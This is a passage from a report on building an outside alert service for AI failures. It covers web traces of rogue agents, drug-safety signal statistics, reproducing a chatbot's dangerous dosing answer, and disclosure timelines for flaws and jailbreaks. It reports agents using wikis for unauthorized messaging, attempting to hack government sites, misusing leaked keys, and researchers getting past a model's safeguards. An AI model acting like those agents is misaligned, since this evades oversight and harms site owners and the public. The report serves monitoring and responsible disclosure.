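Once the group's data was public, others could search for matches. Within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, used his own AI agent to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Other investigators looked for identical strings of data, or for work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Most of the finds were small. According to CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI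 counted 18 previously undisclosed sites and Von Arx's group counted 23, but Reuters couldn't verify every claim.

Public web services have been another good source. The site urlquery.net visits web addresses for its users and publishes a record of each visit, so agents that used it to get round restrictions left public records of their activity. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, some dating back to at least 6 March. The team, led from Transluce, then searched Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in a similar way. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Agenți AI scăpați de sub control au încercat să spargă site-uri guvernamentale* that 13 of 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada contained attempted attacks.

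The table shows how long the public waited. In the Amap case, a volunteer group called Swarmchasers found agents collecting information from a Chinese map service.

| What the agents did | Who found it | When it happened | When the finders published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used DseWiki as a message board | Von Arx's group | 11 May to 22 June | 4 September, 74 days after it stopped |
| Left messages on more than ten other sites | Six sets of investigators | May to July | By 9 September, roughly six weeks or more after it stopped |
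| Tried to hack three public data providers | Transluce and collaborators | 25 May to 21 June | 23 September, 94 days after the last attempt |
| Tried to hack US and Canadian government sites | Transluce and collaborators | 28 May to 17 June | 30 September, 105 days after the last attempt |
| Sent thousands of queries to Amap | Swarmchasers | 28 September to 8 October | 4 October (preliminary report), six days after it began |

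Swarmchasers were able to publish while the Amap activity was still going on because they were already watching urlquery's records. An alert service could watch a handful of public scanners, archives and old wikis in the same way. Computing costs would be modest, but separating agents from spam and ordinary web crawlers takes skilled people, and so far volunteers have done much of the work.

Identifying the model is harder. On the busiest day, 211 of the 1,810 Amap records carried the label "claude", the name of Anthropic's model family. But Infobae reported in *Una flota de agentes de IA vinculada a Tencent recorrió los mapas* (2026) that the code looked more like the work of Chinese models, including Tencent's, and that when the researchers asked one Tencent model what it was, the answer was Claude in 29 of 36 attempts. The agents' requests came from Tencent's cloud. Eicher, Elasky and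 colleagues conclude in *We found a Chinese fleet* (2026) that the agents that called themselves Claude were probably not Claude.

A benchmark can also be misleading about who ran an agent. Agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently while working on a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark. But another company could have been using Google's questions.

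Searches of this kind miss agents that stay on private systems and those whose traces a site owner has already deleted. They can also turn up other people's secrets, such as access keys. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had collected exposed keys and used them to get crime data from an FBI website. One user's key ended up in a public log at Vanderbilt University. Before publishing any data, a researcher who finds such a key should tell its owner and remove it from the data.

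Website owners are often the first to see this activity, but they may not recognise it. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him. An alert service could publish examples of agents' usernames and messages. It could also give people like DseWiki's administrator somewhere to send a sudden burst of strange edits before deleting them.

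## Checking that a reported failure is real

By this stage the outside body may have the woman's conversation, some screenshots from strangers and a couple of wrong answers from its own daily test, but it doesn't yet know whether the chatbot has a fault that justifies a public warning. Medicines regulators have worked with evidence like this for decades. They use statistics to choose which complaints to investigate, then look for better evidence that the medicine caused the problem. An alert service can use the same statistical methods, with some care. Better evidence is easier to get for a chatbot than for a drug, because a tester can ask a chatbot the same question 600 times.

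### How drug regulators find a signal

Doctors, patients and drug companies send more than 1,000 reports a week to the Yellow Card scheme, run by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA. Staff used to assess every report individually, but the MHRA's *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality* describes how software now helps them choose which to assess. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which does the same job, moved its drug reports into a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, in March 2026, according to its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

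Each report records only a suspicion. The patient's illness or another medicine could have caused the reaction, as the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* points out. Raw counts are also a poor guide, since a popular drug will collect more reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer. Regulators therefore ask what share of a drug's reports concern a particular reaction, and whether that share is unusually large compared with other drugs. The calculation starts with four counts:

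| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. A ratio of 1 means that the reaction makes up the same share of reports for the suspect drug as for all other drugs.

Researchers still use the three minimum conditions for a signal that Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*: at least three reports of the reaction, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. If they were unrelated, a value of 4 or more would occur about one time in twenty.

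They tried these thresholds on 15 new drugs with many Yellow Card reports, which narrowed the search to 481 signals. On closer inspection, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about and 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further work.

A ratio based on three or four reports can be high by chance. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that regulators often use the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval instead of the ratio, so a few reports are less likely to set off a signal. The MHRA has replaced the PRR with a related score that pulls extreme values based on few reports back towards 1.

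Regulators use human review as well as the score. MHRA staff review reports of fatal and serious reactions every week, and they assess every report about new medicines under extra monitoring. MHRA's *Guidance on adverse drug reactions* says that a single case might be an important signal for these medicines.

### The ratio for the dosing reports

Suppose the outside body has collected 3,500 reports about chatbots, of which 500 concern the invented chatbot:

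| | Wrong medicine dose | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect chatbot | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| Other chatbots | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

Wrong doses make up 8% of the reports about the suspect chatbot and 2% of those about the others, so the ratio is 4, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 5.9. Chi-squared is about 56. This is a clear signal by the standards of drug safety.

Then a newspaper publishes the woman's story, and 100 more people report wrong doses from the same chatbot. The count becomes 140 out of 600, or 23.3%, and the ratio rises to about 11.7, even though the chatbot is giving wrong answers at the same rate as before.

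The confidence interval now runs from 8.7 to 15.6, entirely above the old one, so the deterioration looks statistically secure. But the interval accounts for chance variation in the counts, not for a newspaper's effect on who decides to report.

Drug safety specialists call this notoriety bias. After a warning in 2001 about rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, French reports of the condition more than doubled, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. The extra reports may well be true. The chatbot could have told all 100 of the newspaper's readers a wrong dose, and their conversations would be useful evidence that the flaw exists, but they couldn't show that it is getting worse.

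The reporting form should therefore ask when the conversation took place and what prompted the person to report it. Analysts can then calculate the ratio from the reports that arrived before the article was published, and keep the later ones for their details.

Publicity about something else can hide a signal. If another 500 people complained that the same chatbot had become too flattering, wrong doses would make up 40 of 1,000 reports instead of 40 of 500, and the ratio would drop from 4 to 2. The MHRA had a much larger version of this problem in 2021, when it received about 425,000 reports on Covid-19 vaccines and 64,000 on everything else. It analyses vaccines separately, partly because certain reactions are over-represented in vaccine reports.

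### Why the ratio works less well for chatbots

An alert service could use the ratio to decide which complaints to investigate first, but it shouldn't put the ratio in an alert. Even for medicines, the ratio cannot establish that a drug caused a reaction or how common the reaction is, and using it for chatbots adds further problems. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites a check of 100 published studies, many of which overstated the evidence for a causal link.

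The biggest problem is the lack of figures on how often people use each chatbot for a given purpose. If people ask the suspect chatbot about medicines four times as often as they ask its rivals, wrong doses could make up four times the share of its reports even though all the chatbots are equally reliable. Researchers have found substitutes for usage figures for some AI systems. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the miles that self-driving cars cover in California, and estimates the use of deepfake software from the number of people who have starred the code on GitHub. There is no public record of dosing questions as good as the mileage data.

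A model can also change while keeping the same name, whereas a tablet of a given drug contains the same substance from year to year. Suppose 400 of the 500 reports date from before the latest update and only 4 of those involve wrong doses, compared with 36 of the 100 since then. The ratio is 0.5 for the old version and 18 for the new one, so the combined ratio of 4 is misleading about both. Analysts should split the reports at every known update, though the groups may then be too small to support firm conclusions.

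Duplicate reports are a worse problem on social media than in a clinic. If 20 of the 40 dosing reports are copies of one screenshot, removing them leaves 20 dosing reports out of 480 and lowers the ratio to 2.1. News outlets also report the same incidents as each other. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, more than four per incident.

Some entries also stand for far more cases than others. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search that database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The count was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Six of the 12 matching entries for 2025 described individual people. The others were safety tests and composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The increase of at least 5,000-fold could therefore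 be mostly due to a change in what the entries describe.

Finally, the ratio can miss a flaw that several products share. If every chatbot gave the wrong dose equally often, and people reported it equally often, the ratio would be 1. The pharmacy's assistant uses the suspect model, so analysts should keep its reports out of the "other chatbots" row.

### Two drug cases

Voluntary reports worked well for SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes medicine that American patients have taken since 2013. By June 2014 the FDA had 20 reports of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in patients taking the drugs, according to AJMC's *FDA Warns That SGLT2 Inhibitors May Result in Ketoacidosis* (2015). The FDA warned the public in May 2015. A later search found 73 cases, all of which had required treatment in a hospital or an emergency department, and in December the FDA (2015) announced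 new label warnings.

The details in the reports were probably as valuable as their number. Doctors expect very high blood sugar in diabetic ketoacidosis, often above 250 mg/dL, but half of the patients whose level was recorded had 211 or less. Some patients got treatment late because nobody recognised the condition. The FDA could therefore tell doctors to check for ketoacidosis even when blood sugar looked unremarkable. The FDA was still slow, issuing its public warning eleven months after the end of the period that produced the first 20 cases.

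Reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients taking GLP-1 medicines such as Wegovy suggested a risk that better evidence did not support. The FDA began to investigate in July 2023. Its first review of clinical trials found no link, but the trials included too few cases to rule one out. It then pooled data from 91 trials, covering 107,910 patients, and compared the insurance records of 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 medicine or an SGLT2 inhibitor. Neither analysis showed an increased risk.

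In January 2026 the FDA asked manufacturers to remove a warning about suicidal behaviour from three weight-loss products (FDA, 2026). The warning had been on the labels since approval because of problems with older weight-loss drugs, not because of the 2023 reports. Still, resolving the doubt those reports raised took two and a half years, and a public warning based on them alone would have been a mistake.

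An outside body can test a suspected failure in a chatbot within days, so it has much less excuse than a drug regulator for publishing based on reports alone.

### Repeating the failure

A tester should begin by repeating the woman's conversation on the same website, word for word, including whatever she typed before the dosing question. A single "eight" would prove very little, so the real test needs many attempts, and a record of each one that would let a stranger repeat it:

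- the product, the website or app, the type of account and the model version, if the product displays it
- the date, time and country
- the settings, such as web search, saved memories and any mode that makes the model reason for longer
- the complete conversation, saved as text, with a screen recording of at least some of the failures

The team should write its plan before it starts testing. For the painkiller, it might choose twelve wordings and ask each one 50 times, always in a new conversation, for 600 trials in total. It should spread the trials over several days, in case the company is trying out different versions on different users. It must also decide in advance when to stop, because testers who stop once they see a failure will tend to overestimate how often it happens. The woman's own conversation doesn't count towards the 600, because it prompted the test.

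The wordings should differ in one respect at a time, such as whether they use the brand name or the generic name. Leading questions such as "I can take twelve of these a day, can't I?" are worth trying, because real users ask them, but the team should report those results separately. Agreeing with a mistaken user is a different fault from giving the wrong number in answer to a neutral question.

The pharmacist can then put the same 600 questions to other products. If the pharmacy's assistant also says "twelve", the alert should name it. If three rival chatbots fail just as often, naming only one would be unfair and unhelpful. Testing rivals also helps check the test itself. If every product answers "twelve" to a particular wording, the pharmacist should reread that wording, since it might describe half-strength tablets.

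Testing the version from before the update shows whether the update is likely to have introduced the flaw. Public websites often offer only the current model, but the developer may keep an older one available through its programming interface for a while. The team should then test both versions through the interface, because differences between the website and the interface could also affect the answers. If the old version is no longer available, earlier results from the daily test may help. At 50 answers a day, twelve days without the flaw before the update give the team 600 answers for comparison.

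Someone then has to decide which answers are wrong, and a person who already believes the chatbot is dangerous may judge its answers more harshly than those of its rivals. To prevent this, an assistant removes the product names, versions and dates and shuffles all the answers together. Two pharmacists grade them separately, and a third settles disagreements.

The pharmacists need a written rule for what counts as a failure, which might be any answer that tells or allows a healthy adult to take more than eight tablets in a day. The rule should cover awkward cases, such as "up to twelve, but check the packet". They might count that answer as a failure because it still contains a dangerous number, but put it in a separate column. Refusals also need their own column, because a refusal doesn't give a wrong dose but doesn't show that the chatbot would give the right one either.

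Testing both versions of the chatbot, the pharmacy's assistant and three rivals would produce 3,600 answers. At 15 seconds per answer, each pharmacist would spend 15 hours reading. Software could set aside the answers that plainly say "eight", provided the pharmacists also read a random sample of those to check for failures.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the current version gives 18 wrong answers in 600 trials. The estimated failure rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9% to 4.7%. If many teams ran the same test and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. In the invented example the true rate is 2%, so this team has overestimated it by half, but its interval contains it. With 100,000 dosing questions a day, the interval corresponds to between 1,900 and 4,700 wrong answers a day. An alert that gave only the central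 figure of 3,000 would sound more certain than it should.

The old version gives no wrong answers in 600 trials. Its failure rate could still be above zero, but it is probably not above 0.5%, because at that rate 600 correct answers in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials is a quick way to get the 0.5% limit.

The difference between 18 failures and 0 is very unlikely to be luck. If both versions were equally likely to fail, the chance that all 18 failures came from the new version would be less than one in 250,000. The alert could reasonably say that the problem appeared with the update.

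These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which may not be true when wordings are repeated. Suppose 15 of the 18 failures came from a single wording, say the brand name together with "toothache". That wording fails 30% of the time (with an interval of roughly 19% to 44%), while the other eleven together fail about 0.5% of the time. The overall 3% then depends on the team's decision to make this wording one-twelfth of the test. If only one user in twenty asks that way, the rate across all users would be about 2%. The alert should describe the risky wording so that users can avoid it and developers can investigate it.

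Rare failures take far more trials to observe. The table shows how many trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and how long they would take by hand at a minute each.

| True failure rate | Trials needed | Time by hand | Wrong answers a day if 100,000 people ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 2.5 hours | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 50 hours | 100 |
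| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 500 hours | 10 |

More than half of 600-question tests could therefore miss a failure rate of 0.1%. The team should base the size of the test on the lowest failure rate that would justify a warning. A rate of one in a thousand would surely justify one if the chatbot recommends a possibly fatal dose. If it misquotes a pharmacy's opening hours, a test of 149 questions is enough.

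Seeing a failure once is also much easier than measuring its rate. If a model fails on 0.1% of questions, a test of 3,000 questions would produce three failures on average, but one or six would not be surprising. The outside body could report that the failure happens and is rare, but it shouldn't use counts this small to compare two products.

### From "it can" to "it caused the harm"

If the full conversation is available and nothing in it pushes the model towards "twelve", a single wrong answer shows that the chatbot can give a dangerous dose. Many tests stop there, including the US government's covert tests of four chatbots in spring 2026.

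The outside body can say that the chatbot gives dangerous doses in use only if it has results from repeated tests of the public product, using questions that ordinary customers would ask. Conversations from real users strengthen the case. The man with toothache is a useful example because he asked in his own words and wasn't trying to make the chatbot fail. A failure that appears only after a tester types three pages of strange instructions might still deserve an alert, but the alert would have to describe it as an attack.

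It is harder to show that the answer put the woman in hospital. Regulators ask similar questions about drugs. The European Medicines Agency's *GVP Module IX* lists the timing of the reaction, a plausible mechanism, other possible causes, and what happened when the patient stopped taking the medicine or started again. For the woman, the main questions would be these:

- Did she ask the chatbot before she started taking twelve tablets a day, or afterwards? The conversation's timestamp and her pharmacy receipt may help.
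- Did she get the number from anywhere else, such as a relative or an old packet?
- Was she taking a cold remedy that contained the same painkiller?
- Do her blood tests fit an overdose of this drug, and does her doctor think that twelve tablets a day would explain them?

The question about other medicines is easy to neglect. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* describes 81 patients whose jawbone died after they took bone-strengthening drugs. The condition was blamed on those drugs alone, although the patients had also received chemotherapy, steroids or both.

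Reproducing the chatbot's answer may show that it would probably have told her "twelve" on 3 March, but it can't show whether she acted on that answer. The link between answer and harm is easier to trace with a wrong dose, because she read a number and swallowed that number of tablets. It is much harder to trace in cases of self-harm, because people who talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are already in distress. Mengesha and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting the conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, whether or not anyone was hurt.

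An alert about the painkiller answer can go out before anyone establishes whether the answer put the woman in hospital, because the alert is about the chatbot's flaw. If her doctor hasn't confirmed the connection, the alert can include the fact that a user reported going to hospital after following the answer, but not a claim that the chatbot caused it.

### Publish, keep investigating or close

DCVMN (2026), a network of vaccine manufacturers in developing countries, describes a process with three possible outcomes. A confirmed signal requires action, an indeterminate one needs continued monitoring, and a refuted one needs nothing more. The outside body could use the same outcomes with this checklist:

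| Question | Publish | Keep investigating | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence genuine? | The team has seen the failure itself and saved the full conversations | There is only a cropped screenshot, but the user may send more | Someone altered the evidence, or the full conversation explains the answer |
| Does the failure recur in the product people use? | Yes, with ordinary questions | Only once, or only through the programming interface | No, in a test large enough to catch a rate worth a warning |
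| Is the answer really wrong? | Blind graders agree, and an expert has confirmed the correct answer | The graders disagree often enough to change the result | The answer was right for the question |
| Is the product clear? | Yes, with the dates of the tests | The model changed during the test, or related products are untested | The failure came from another product, and the team has opened a case on that one |
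| Could it do serious harm? | An expert says yes | The expert needs more information | The worst likely result is trivial |

The outside body should publish only when every answer falls in the "Publish" column. A single answer in the "Close" column ends the case. In all other cases, the team should do more work and set a date for the next decision, so that further testing doesn't indefinitely delay a warning about a dangerous flaw.

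The checklist deliberately leaves out how many people were exposed to the failure. Mengesha and colleagues advise against giving any estimate when the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest, for instance when the range runs from 100 people to more than 10,000. In that case, the people writing the alert can give the failure rate from the tests and say that nobody outside the company knows how many people have asked.

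A developer may also quietly fix the flaw between the woman's report and the first test. The team would then get 600 correct answers about a failure that really happened. It should close such a case as "not reproduced" instead of "refuted", and record the number of trials and the dates. If another patient reports the answer "twelve" in May, the team can reopen the file and start with her wording.

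## When to tell the developer, when to tell the public, and the legal risks

Once the pharmacists have confirmed that the chatbot sometimes answers "twelve", the outside body can tell the developer privately, warn the public, or do both at once. People who find security flaws in software have faced this choice for decades, and many now use coordinated disclosure. Its deadlines are a useful starting point but would leave chatbot users unwarned for too long.

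### How coordinated disclosure works in software

The finder sends the company a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The company acknowledges the report, investigates and prepares a fix, and the two sides agree when to publish. If the company doesn't answer, the finder can ask the coordination centre CERT/CC to act as a go-between, or can publish alone. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* notes that hard-to-reach companies often become easier to reach after a vulnerability or two is published without their involvement.

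CERT/CC and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, both set a publication date at the start. The table draws on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Project Zero's *90+30 policy*.

| Situation | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days after the report | 90 days after the report |
| The company releases a fix in time | Publishes at 45 days, unless the parties agree another date | Publishes details 30 days after the fix |
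| The company has no fix by the deadline | Publishes anyway | Publishes at 90 days, but may allow 14 more if a fix is nearly ready |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | May publish sooner | Cuts the 90 days to 7, with a possible 3 more |
| The fix requires a change to a technical standard | May publish later | No separate rule |

If a company releases a fix on day 47, for example, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77, so users have a month to install it. A company can't extend CERT/CC's 45-day period by ignoring its messages, because the period starts with the first attempt to make contact, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.

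CERT/CC (2000) announced its 45-day deadline in October of that year. In its experience, finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they must publish everything themselves to force the company to act. A deadline gives them a reason to wait while still pressing the company to act quickly. CERT/CC considers 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help.

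Project Zero's deadline is meant to make fixes faster, make them more thorough and get more users to install them (Willis, 2021). Around 2020, the team reported that companies were meeting its 90-day deadline for 97.7% of the flaws it found (Security Magazine, *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*). A small nonprofit without Google's name might not get such prompt attention.

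A fix can also be delayed after one company has repaired a component, because the makers of phones that contain it may take months to pass the repair on to their customers. In July 2025 Project Zero therefore began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the company and product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) calls this notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The pharmacy chain is in much the same position as the phone makers, and a similar notice would prompt it to check its own assistant while the developer was still working on the model.

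### Why the software timetable suits language models badly

Users of a phone with an unfixed vulnerability often can't do much until the fix arrives, so they lose little if nobody tells them. A warning about the invented chatbot would be more useful, because someone with a headache can read the packet straight away. If the outside body kept quiet for CERT/CC's 45 days, the chatbot would give another 90,000 wrong answers, and over Project Zero's 90 days it would give 180,000.

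Some software groups already reason this way about flaws that attackers are using. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, doesn't allow a project more than seven days before disclosure merely because it needs longer to write a fix, since every day without a warning does more harm.

There may also be no complete fix to wait for. A software company can usually remove a bug by correcting the code, but a model's developer may only make the bad answer rarer. If the developer cut the painkiller error from one answer in fifty to one in a thousand, the chatbot would still give a hundred wrong doses a day. Rethink Priorities' 2023 report *AI Safety Bounties* predicted that AI flaws would be harder to fix quickly than software bugs.

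Google has made a similar argument about jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, because some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But blocking one class doesn't prevent others, so the outside body and the developer should agree early about what will count as fixed. For the painkiller, they might require 3,000 new trials without a wrong dose, which would mean the failure rate was probably below one in a thousand.

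A developer can change a chatbot's model for everyone on its website at once, so users there, unlike phone owners, don't need Project Zero's extra 30 days to install a fix. A deployer that stays on an older version, or runs a downloaded copy, may still need that time.

Different developers' models often share a flaw, as Longpre and Appel point out. If a researcher told only one developer about a jailbreak and published it after that developer's fix, people could try it on everyone else's models. CERT/CC often tells other companies before publication, including some whose products turn out to be unaffected. An alert service should do the same and set one publication date for all developers, or the slowest could delay the warning indefinitely. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* supports a process for developers to tell one another about risks and fixes, and mentions a pilot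 with other labs, but sets no deadlines.

Publishing the details of a jailbreak can be more dangerous than publishing those of a software bug, because anyone can copy and paste a jailbreak, while turning a bug description into an attack may take skill. Government Technology reported that CERT/CC decided in 2000 to publish warnings without "exploits", the code that shows how to use a vulnerability. An alert service for language models could similarly name the product, the kind of harm and the precaution, but withhold the prompt and the harmful output.

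Readers then have to take the claim on trust. To reduce this problem, the service can ask a second testing group to reproduce the result confidentially and confirm it publicly under its own name. The service can also publish a "hash" of the full report, a short string that a computer calculates from the text. If the service later releases the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text has not changed.

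### Four questions that set the date

An alert service could decide most cases by asking four questions:

- Is the flaw already harming people, or is it likely to during ordinary use?
- Can users protect themselves now?
- Would the details help someone do harm?
- Is the developer responding?

The service would always tell the developer first, even if only by a day. How long it then waits before telling the public depends mainly on whether people are being harmed and whether they can do anything about it. The periods in this table are suggestions adapted from the software deadlines.

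| Harm under way? | Can users act? | When to warn the public | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One day after telling the developer | A chatbot gives too high a dose |
| Yes | No | After a fix, or after 7 days at the latest | Recruitment software wrongly rejects older applicants |
| No | Yes | A short notice after 7 days, and a full alert by day 45 | Hidden text on a web page could make an assistant send out private files, but there is no sign of an attack |
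| No | No | After a fix, or after 45 days at the latest | A jailbreak gets weapons advice from a model, but there is no sign of misuse |

If the details of a flaw would help someone do harm, the service should not publish them, even after the deadline. Project Zero publishes at its deadline whether or not a fix exists, which puts pressure on the company. Doing the same with a jailbreak that produces instructions for a chemical weapon would be reckless. The service can still apply pressure by announcing that the flaw exists and how long the developer has known about it.

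A responsive developer acknowledges the report within a day or two, puts someone in charge of it and gives dates for the work. If the flaw isn't harming anyone, such a developer could reasonably get another 45 days before publication. But if people are being harmed, for example by taking the wrong dose of a medicine, the developer's cooperation shouldn't delay the alert. A developer that never replies gets no extension, and the service should use the waiting time to contact deployers, CERT/CC and any relevant regulator.

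### The painkiller case

Suppose the outside body finishes checking its results on a Monday morning. Harm is already happening, since a woman has been in hospital and the chatbot is still giving the same answer. Users can protect themselves by following the instructions on the packet. The question that leads the chatbot to answer "twelve" is of no use to an attacker.

The body sends the developer its test record, the saved conversations and a draft of the warning, and says it will publish at 10 am on Tuesday. It also writes to the pharmacy chain about the results for the chain's assistant. That afternoon the developer replies that it has reproduced the error and can fix it in ten days. Because the chatbot would give 20,000 more wrong answers in that time, the body publishes as planned.

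The day's notice also has a drawback, since the model will give about 2,000 wrong answers in that time. But it gives the developer a chance to point out a mistake in the test, or to add a stopgap such as telling everyone who asks about doses to check the packet. If the developer disputes the finding, the body can publish the developer's statement beside the warning, as CERT/CC does for software companies.

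Even if the developer corrected the chatbot on Monday night, the warning should go out. Someone who asked last week may still be taking twelve tablets a day, and the correction won't reach them unless they ask again.

If a jailbreak produced weapons advice, the service would instead give the developer up to 45 days, tell other developers whose models shared the flaw, and never publish the prompt. The service would also need a developer willing to take the report.

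### Getting developers to take reports

The coordination centre that Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed in 2025 was part of a larger plan. Developers would accept standard flaw reports, including anonymous ones, and stay in touch with the tester while working on a fix. Developers would also offer rewards, or "bounties", for safety flaws as well as security ones. The centre would set the publication date and consider requests for more time.

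The evidence for safety bounties is thin. In 2022 OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's problematic answers. It received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that OpenAI's researchers learned nothing valuable from the entries, but mostly blamed mistakes in setting up the contest. OpenAI did not release the entries. Rethink Priorities warned that bounties could keep examples of AI failures from the public if companies required secrecy.

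Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks that produced help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the company graded their findings against criteria they couldn't see. Anthropic's agreement barred participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. It was also unclear whether participants could tell another developer about a jailbreak that worked on its models too.

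Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. SpaceXAI did give an email address for reporting problems with its models, and in October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request. His report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

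Fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the matter, since both find jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments. They accept that some secrecy is necessary, and would let an NDA cover prompts and harmful outputs, provided researchers could tell governments and other affected developers, and could describe their findings in general terms once the problem is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

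Anthropic already had a more open programme for one kind of jailbreak. Anyone could report ways to get prohibited help with cyberattacks from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and they didn't have to sign an NDA. They could also tell other developers, and could publish once they had agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme paid no rewards. Anthropic announced it after the US government intervened over a jailbreak of that model.

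### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

At 5.21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reported that the Commerce Department had imposed the restriction as an export control in a private letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a blogger whose script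 was sending the model a message every minute, lost access at 9.59 pm.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

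Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same code. Even so, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

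The dates and the loss of access are well established, but it is not clear how much danger there was. Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to call the finding minor. Anthropic says government testers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to address the models' security risks, which suggests the department still thought there were some.

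The effects also spread beyond one company. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners because of the model's capabilities, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

Anthropic later published a draft scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it was developing with partners. Scores run from 0 to 4 and are based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0. Judging by Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's finding would probably score 0.

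Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge of jailbreaks in its own models, but comparing them with existing tools is sensible. Before taking a jailbreak to a government, an alert service should try the same request on older and rival models and include the results. It should also say what action it thinks the finding justifies, because officials may go much further than the finder intended. Anthropic's account of 30 June does not mention whether Amazon told Anthropic before the government learned of the report.

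### Legal risks for testers and publishers

The most likely problem for a tester is losing their account. Longpre and Appel note that terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A company could read either phrase broadly enough to cover a safety test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that trying to get harmful answers also breaks developers' usage policies. A pharmacist who types ordinary questions about painkillers runs little risk under such rules, but could well break them by using a script to ask the same questions 3,000 times.

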